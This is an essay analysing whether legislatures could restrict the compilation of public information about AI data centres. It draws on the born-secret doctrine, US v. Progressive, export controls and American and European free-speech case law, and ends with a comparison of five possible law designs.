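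Legislators have had many chances to pass such a law. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted 473 data centre bills for the 2026 sessions. Many of the bills that deal with information would make more of it public. Miller (2026), in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*, reports that lawmakers in more than a dozen states tried to stop public bodies from signing non-disclosure agreements about data centres. Business groups resisted, and by August only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure.

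In the U.S. Congress, *H.R. 8488* (2026) would require AI data centre developers to disclose information before building, and KSL's *Utah senator proposes bills on data center transparency* describes two Senate bills with a similar aim. Representative Suhas Subramanyam's bill is about security, but his office's *Rep. Subramanyam Introduces Bill to Protect Homes and Property Near Data Centers* (2026) presents it as protection for neighbours, some of whom live within 100 feet of a data centre.

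No known bill in Congress or a state legislature targets people who compile public facts about AI computing. It is much less certain that no such proposal exists in agency rules, policy papers or other countries, where one could go unnoticed. The few existing laws that come close to a ban are the best guide to how one might work.

### Secret from the moment of creation

Under the Atomic Energy Act, much of the information about an entire subject, atomic weapons and energy, is secret. FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, explains that the 1946 version continued the wartime controls on information about atomic bombs and called the protected information "Restricted Data". The 1954 version, still in force, covers data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, and the use of those materials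 to produce energy. It excludes data the government has declassified.

Restricted Data is secret as soon as anyone creates it, so lawyers call it "born secret". Ordinary classification requires an official's decision and covers only the government's own information. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that the born-secret rule applies even to university research. The government doesn't have to show that anyone leaked the information or took it from official files, as the media lawyer James Goodale explained in *‘Born Classified’* (1979).

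Goodale was writing about the only case in which a court has directly considered how this rule fits with free speech. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for The Progressive magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. In February 1979 the magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. The department offered to help rewrite the parts it considered secret. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

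The New York Review of Books says that Morland used only public and legally available information. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, say that he also interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees. But Judge Warren, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), found that the article contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that he could not find in the public literature. The judge had a statement from Hans Bethe, a physicist who had published on the bomb, that the concepts were unknown outside the government's weapons programmes. The case is therefore not a clean test of whether a government can suppress a combination of purely public facts.

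The government nevertheless argued that it could censor information from the public domain if the information threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm once "drawn together, synthesized and collated". Warren didn't adopt this as a general rule, but he gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to pick out the relevant facts and make the right guesses. His example of such skill was G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine. Epoch AI similarly calculates a building's capacity from a photograph of its fans. On Warren's reasoning, the capacity figure could count as new information even though anyone can buy the photograph.

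Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. Only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test. He reasoned that a court could later correct the mistake of silencing a magazine, but that a nuclear war would be irreversible. In March 1979 he ordered The Progressive not to publish the disputed parts, and wrote that as far as he knew no American court had done this before.

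No higher court decided whether Warren was right. While his order was in force, a newspaper, the Press Connection, published a letter about the bomb that made the order pointless, and the government dropped its case. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October. According to The Progressive, it ran the article as its November cover story. Warren's decision doesn't bind other courts, though they can cite it.

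The Atomic Energy Act doesn't apply to an ordinary map of data centres, because the location and number of AI chips are not data about nuclear weapons or materials. Congress would have to write a new law to forbid one.

### Proposals to classify AI research

Mark and Scher examine what such a law might look like for AI research. Officials would classify dangerous research methods even if a private company or university had discovered them, and anyone who published them would face penalties like those for publishing other classified information. They compare chips to the material in a nuclear weapon and advances in algorithms to nuclear physics. Their scheme would restrict the algorithms, so it would cover a paper on a more efficient way to train a model but not an estimate of Google's capacity in Omaha.

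Mark and Scher still expect legal trouble. Congress would have to give an agency this power explicitly, because courts no longer let agencies infer such broad powers from old statutes. The government would then have to meet the very strict test for stopping publication in advance. Judge Warren had evidence of what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI.

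Zhang and Henderson argue that, under the existing act, a court might well find that a developer had communicated Restricted Data if its AI model combined public sources into a workable bomb design. They cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student who designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information in 1976 and whose work, they say, the government classified. They suspect that secrecy may be the wrong tool if ordinary people can soon reconstruct such designs with AI, and suggest controlling later steps instead. For a data centre, the equivalent would be guarding the substation or building a second power line.

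The act's 1954 revision, however, let more nuclear information reach industry. An article in The National Interest (2025) cites that revision as a model for clear, centralised AI regulation that encourages commercial development.

A "born secret" rule would work badly for capacity estimates. People need to know when they have created a secret, and someone who draws the inside of a bomb will almost certainly know. But a rule against "information that reveals large AI computing capacity" would cover Elon Musk's posts about his own data centres, a utility's demand forecast and a neighbour's photograph of a row of chillers. A narrower definition, such as one limited to weak points shared by several sites, would be easier to apply and would not cover most of Epoch's database.

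### A law that already reaches compilers

The Intelligence Identities Protection Act of 1982 comes closer to punishing compilation than the Atomic Energy Act does. Congress passed it in response to opponents of the CIA who published the names of its officers in the 1970s. They had identified some of the officers by comparing public State Department directories. One part of the act applies to people who have never had access to classified information.

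A prosecutor must prove that the defendant engaged in a "pattern of activities" intended to identify and expose covert agents, and had reason to believe that this would harm American intelligence work. The defendant must also have known that the information identified an agent and that the government was actively hiding the agent's role. The maximum sentence is three years. Someone could in principle commit this crime using only directories, but the known convictions under the act are of current or former CIA employees, so the provision on outsiders remains largely untested.

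A version of this law for data centres would fit only a government data centre whose existence officials were trying to conceal. Epoch has a pattern of activities, but its aim is to inform the public, and the American government isn't hiding Google's building in Omaha. A developer that uses a shell company is keeping a commercial secret rather than a state secret.

### Information that companies publish or hand over

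American export controls restrict information as well as goods. An engineer who emails instructions for making an advanced chip to a foreign factory may need a licence. But the Export Administration Regulations exclude "published" technology, which is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Technology can qualify if it is shared on a website, at an open conference or through a subscription that anyone can buy.

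Epoch's public map easily fits this exclusion for published information, but hardly needs it, because the regulations cover information for developing, producing or using a controlled item, and knowing the number of chips at a site doesn't help anyone make chips. A paid dataset may not count as "published" if its customers have promised not to share it, but it still usually contains no controlled technology.

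Writing a report for a foreign intelligence service is riskier. The regulations also bar Americans without a licence from supporting certain foreign military intelligence bodies, including those of China and Russia, and the ban can cover services that involve no controlled goods or technology. An American who writes a private report on data centres for Chinese military intelligence might therefore break export law even if every source is public. The law would be regulating her work for the customer, as foreign-agent laws do.

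Another American law, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, protects information that companies voluntarily give to the government. A company can send the Department of Homeland Security details of a facility's weaknesses that aren't usually public. If the department accepts them, they become exempt from federal and state public records laws, and an official who knowingly discloses them without authority can go to prison for up to a year.

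This act deliberately does not restrict outside compilers. It preserves the right to obtain the same information independently and use it in any lawful way. If Microsoft told the department that two of its sites depended on one substation, an analyst couldn't get the submission, but she could still publish that fact if she found it in permits and utility filings.

### Free speech in the United States

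A law against publishing a compilation would almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge. One question is whether a court could stop publication in advance, known as a prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from continuing to publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that he couldn't find that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and later courts have often used his opinion as the test.

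Warren distinguished the hydrogen bomb article from the Pentagon Papers, which were historical and which the government had given no convincing reason to fear beyond embarrassment. He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, whereas no statute had specifically banned the newspapers' articles. A map of data centres is current, which helps the government's case a little. But the damage would depend on someone choosing to attack, getting past the guards and hitting something that mattered, so it would be hard to call it immediate or certain. A new statute would give the government the legal authority it lacked in 1971, but it would not make an attack any more likely.

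Separate limits apply to punishment after publication. In Smith v. Daily Mail (1979), West Virginia had charged two newspapers with printing the name of a 14-year-old accused of killing a classmate. Their reporters heard about the shooting on police radio and got the name from witnesses, police and a prosecutor. The Supreme Court held that a state normally can't punish the publication of truthful, lawfully obtained information on a matter of public importance unless it needs to do so to protect an interest "of the highest order". Preventing a deadly attack could be such an interest, but a legislature would still have to show that the ban was needed and would work. That would be hard to show for a location visible from a public road.

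The Court has extended this protection to some information that a source obtained illegally. In Bartnicki v. Vopper (2001), an unknown person had secretly recorded a phone call between two union officials about a teachers' pay dispute, and a radio host played the tape. The Court held that the host, who had no part in the recording, could not be liable for broadcasting it. A journalist who receives an unsolicited leaked chip count may be able to rely on this decision, but the engineer who broke a confidentiality agreement to leak it could not. The decision did not settle whether this protection covers leaked trade secrets.

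Data also count as speech, at least for most purposes. Pharmacies keep records of which drugs each doctor prescribes, and data companies buy these records to help drug makers target their sales visits. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing without the doctor's consent, but allowed other uses. In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the Court struck down the law 6–3 because it singled out a particular kind of speaker and message. The majority described creating and sharing information as speech.

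A law that forbade selling AI capacity estimates to journalists but allowed selling them to utilities and investors would have much the same defect as Vermont's. The Court suggested that a broader privacy law with only a few exceptions might have been easier to defend. A legislature would have difficulty taking that approach here, because a ban with fewer exceptions would also suppress more speech, and data centres have no personal privacy to protect.

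The government has much more freedom to restrict help for a particular dangerous recipient. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Court upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist groups training or expert advice, even about peaceful methods such as petitioning the United Nations. The ban didn't cover independent writing that supported the same groups. A federal explosives law makes a similar distinction, punishing someone who shares bomb-making instructions intending their use in a violent crime, or who gives them to a particular person knowing that the person plans one. This law can apply even if the instructions come from a library book, because the crime depends on the sharer's intent or knowledge.

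### Europe's balancing test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but lets states restrict it on listed grounds, including national security and preventing crime. A restriction must have a clear basis in law, serve one of those aims and be "necessary in a democratic society". To prove necessity, the European Court of Human Rights requires the state to show a pressing social need and keep the restriction proportionate to it. The Court gives national authorities some room for judgement, especially on security.

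The European court scrutinises prior restraints very closely but doesn't presume them invalid the way American courts do. Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom (1991) concerned a British court order that stopped two newspapers from reporting the contents of Spycatcher, a memoir by a former intelligence officer. The European court accepted the order for the first year, but found that continuing it after the book came out in the United States in July 1987 violated Article 10, because the contents were no longer confidential.

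A Dutch case four years later applied similar reasoning on a smaller scale. Police had seized an issue of a magazine, Bluf!, because it contained an old report by the security service. The staff reprinted the issue and sold about 2,500 copies in the streets of Amsterdam. The court held that the authorities could no longer justify withdrawing the issue from circulation once those copies had been sold.

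Both decisions would help someone who publishes a map made from open permits. A government could reply that the individual facts were public but the map wasn't, and note that the same court accepted Finland's ban on publishing tax records in bulk. That argument would be weaker for data centres, because Finland was protecting people's privacy, whereas a data centre's owner mostly has commercial interests. The government would need to show what the map added for an attacker and why hiding a few details would not be enough.

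Secret work for a paying client gets less protection. In Hadjianastassiou v. Greece (1992), an air force officer had given a private company a technical study of guided missiles, and a military court gave him a suspended five-month sentence. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, partly because he had run a missile project and owed a duty of confidence. A civilian analyst with no such duty would have a better case, though working for a hostile intelligence service would remove much of that advantage.

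### Five possible designs

The table compares five laws a legislature might pass, from narrowest to broadest. The last column gives a rough forecast, since no court has ruled on any of them.

| Law | Public map of sites | Paid dataset | Report for a hostile foreign service | Likely result in an American court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on knowing transfer to a hostile state | Legal, if the law exempts general publication | Illegal only if the seller knows who is buying | Illegal | Probably survives |
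| Compulsory delay or less detail | Late or vague | Late or vague, and worth less | Little effect, since nobody publishes it | Probably fails |
| Duty to consult officials before release | Legal after consultation | Legal after consultation | Little effect, since the author would stay silent | Doubtful, and worse if officials can refuse |
| Licence for compilers | Illegal without a licence | Illegal without a licence | Illegal without a licence | Very likely fails for general publication |
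| General ban | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal | Almost certainly fails |

A transfer ban has a precedent in personal data law. A 2024 federal law forbids data brokers to supply Americans' sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. It exempts people who provide news or information that is available to the general public. A law on data centres would need a similar exemption, because otherwise putting a map online would count as supplying it to the listed countries.

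Such a ban would affect private datasets most. SemiAnalysis might have to check whether a new customer in Dubai was buying for the Revolutionary Guard. If the law punished only knowing transfers, a seller deceived by a front company would be safe. So would a seller who avoided asking questions, unless the law treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The ban would add little to existing foreign-agent and export laws when a report was written under a foreign service's direction, but it would add more when an American volunteered one.

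Delaying disclosure is already a common way to control sources. WLRN's *Florida House weakens transparency requirement in data center bill, sends to Senate* (2026) reports that the sponsor of Florida's one-year secrecy period for planned sites wanted to protect proprietary information while companies choose a location. WGCU's *Fierce competition for data centers in Florida* (2026) reports a more specific reason from Senator Bryan Avila, that land prices would rise if sellers knew who the buyer was. Senator Jason Pizzo objected to giving large buyers extra protection in their negotiations. The price argument also no longer applies once the buyer owns the land.

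A law that made compilers wait a year before publishing, for security reasons, would achieve less than it seems to. If a campus takes two years to build, a map published a year after construction starts still reaches an attacker a year before the campus opens. A much longer delay would keep neighbours from learning about the project while they could still influence it.

Publishing less detail could reduce the danger without hiding everything. Under an early version of Utah's House Bill 76, data centres would have told the state how much water they used, but the public would have seen only anonymous totals, according to UPR's *How much water do AI data centers use?* (2026). Conservation groups objected that residents couldn't look up a particular site. A rule forcing Epoch to publish only state totals would raise the same objection and a constitutional one, because Epoch's estimates are its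 own speech.

A duty to consult can give the government time to go to court, as happened when The Progressive asked it to check the article. A compiler who expected the same treatment would have good reason to publish first. Britain has a gentler system, in which editors can ask the secretary of a joint committee of officials and journalists whether a story would damage national security. The advice is not binding. Warren proposed a similar arrangement, in which a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge would negotiate the disputed passages.

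Voluntary consultation could work well for a map of weak points, because it gives the owner time to fix them. A legal duty to consult would be harder to justify for routine updates. Epoch revises its estimates often, and an official with no deadline could block revisions by not replying.

Licensing would require the government to decide who counts as a compiler. Cleanview would probably count, but so might a newspaper with a spreadsheet of local permits or a residents' group with a map. Mark and Scher list the safeguards that courts expect when officials license speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. Those safeguards make a scheme less arbitrary, but they don't justify requiring permission to add up the generators listed in a public permit.

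Two earlier disputes suggest that courts would be sceptical of such a law. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. A trial judge agreed that software could be speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In Lowe v. SEC (1985), the Supreme Court read a law on investment advisers as allowing an unregistered adviser to publish general newsletters, which it distinguished from advice tailored to a client. A law requiring a licence to write confidential site assessments for individual clients might therefore be easier to defend than one requiring a licence to publish a database.

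A general ban would be the simplest law to write but the hardest to enforce, because Epoch's data already exist in many copies and a compiler in London could keep using American permits and European satellite images. American researchers, neighbours and small companies would lose the information, while states with their own satellites would lose very little. The ban would also deprive governments of outside estimates that could prompt an investigation, unless it exempted every analyst who might supply them.

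### The best case on each side

The strongest case for a restriction concerns maps of shared weak points, like Sean Gorman's map of fibre-optic cables, rather than capacity totals. A similar map of AI sites could help a small group do far more damage than attacking a building at random would. Publication is also irreversible. Warren saw no plausible reason why voters needed a bomb's technical details to debate nuclear policy, and voters can likewise debate data centres without knowing which transformer to attack. The public would lose little from a ban that covered only such details and lasted only as long as the weakness did.

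Opponents can accept all of that and still object that officials would have to define what counts as a weak point, and that owners would have a strong incentive to claim one. xAI's gas turbines in Memphis, for example, polluted the air and also supplied power to a site, so an operator could use a security law to hide them. Someone abroad could publish the same map, and charging the compiler would draw attention to its accuracy. In 1979 the US government spent half a year trying to block a magazine article, which then ran as a cover story.

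The supporters' argument is much stronger for a map like Gorman's than for a list of sites, but even for such a map, a legislature should have to show how much danger it adds to what attackers could find anyway. Without that evidence, a ban on knowingly helping a hostile service is easier to justify than a ban on publishing. However, a ban on helping would not stop the service from reading whatever the compiler publishes. To prevent that, a legislature would have to restrict what everyone else can read too, and the American and European cases both make such a restriction very hard to defend when the facts are already public.
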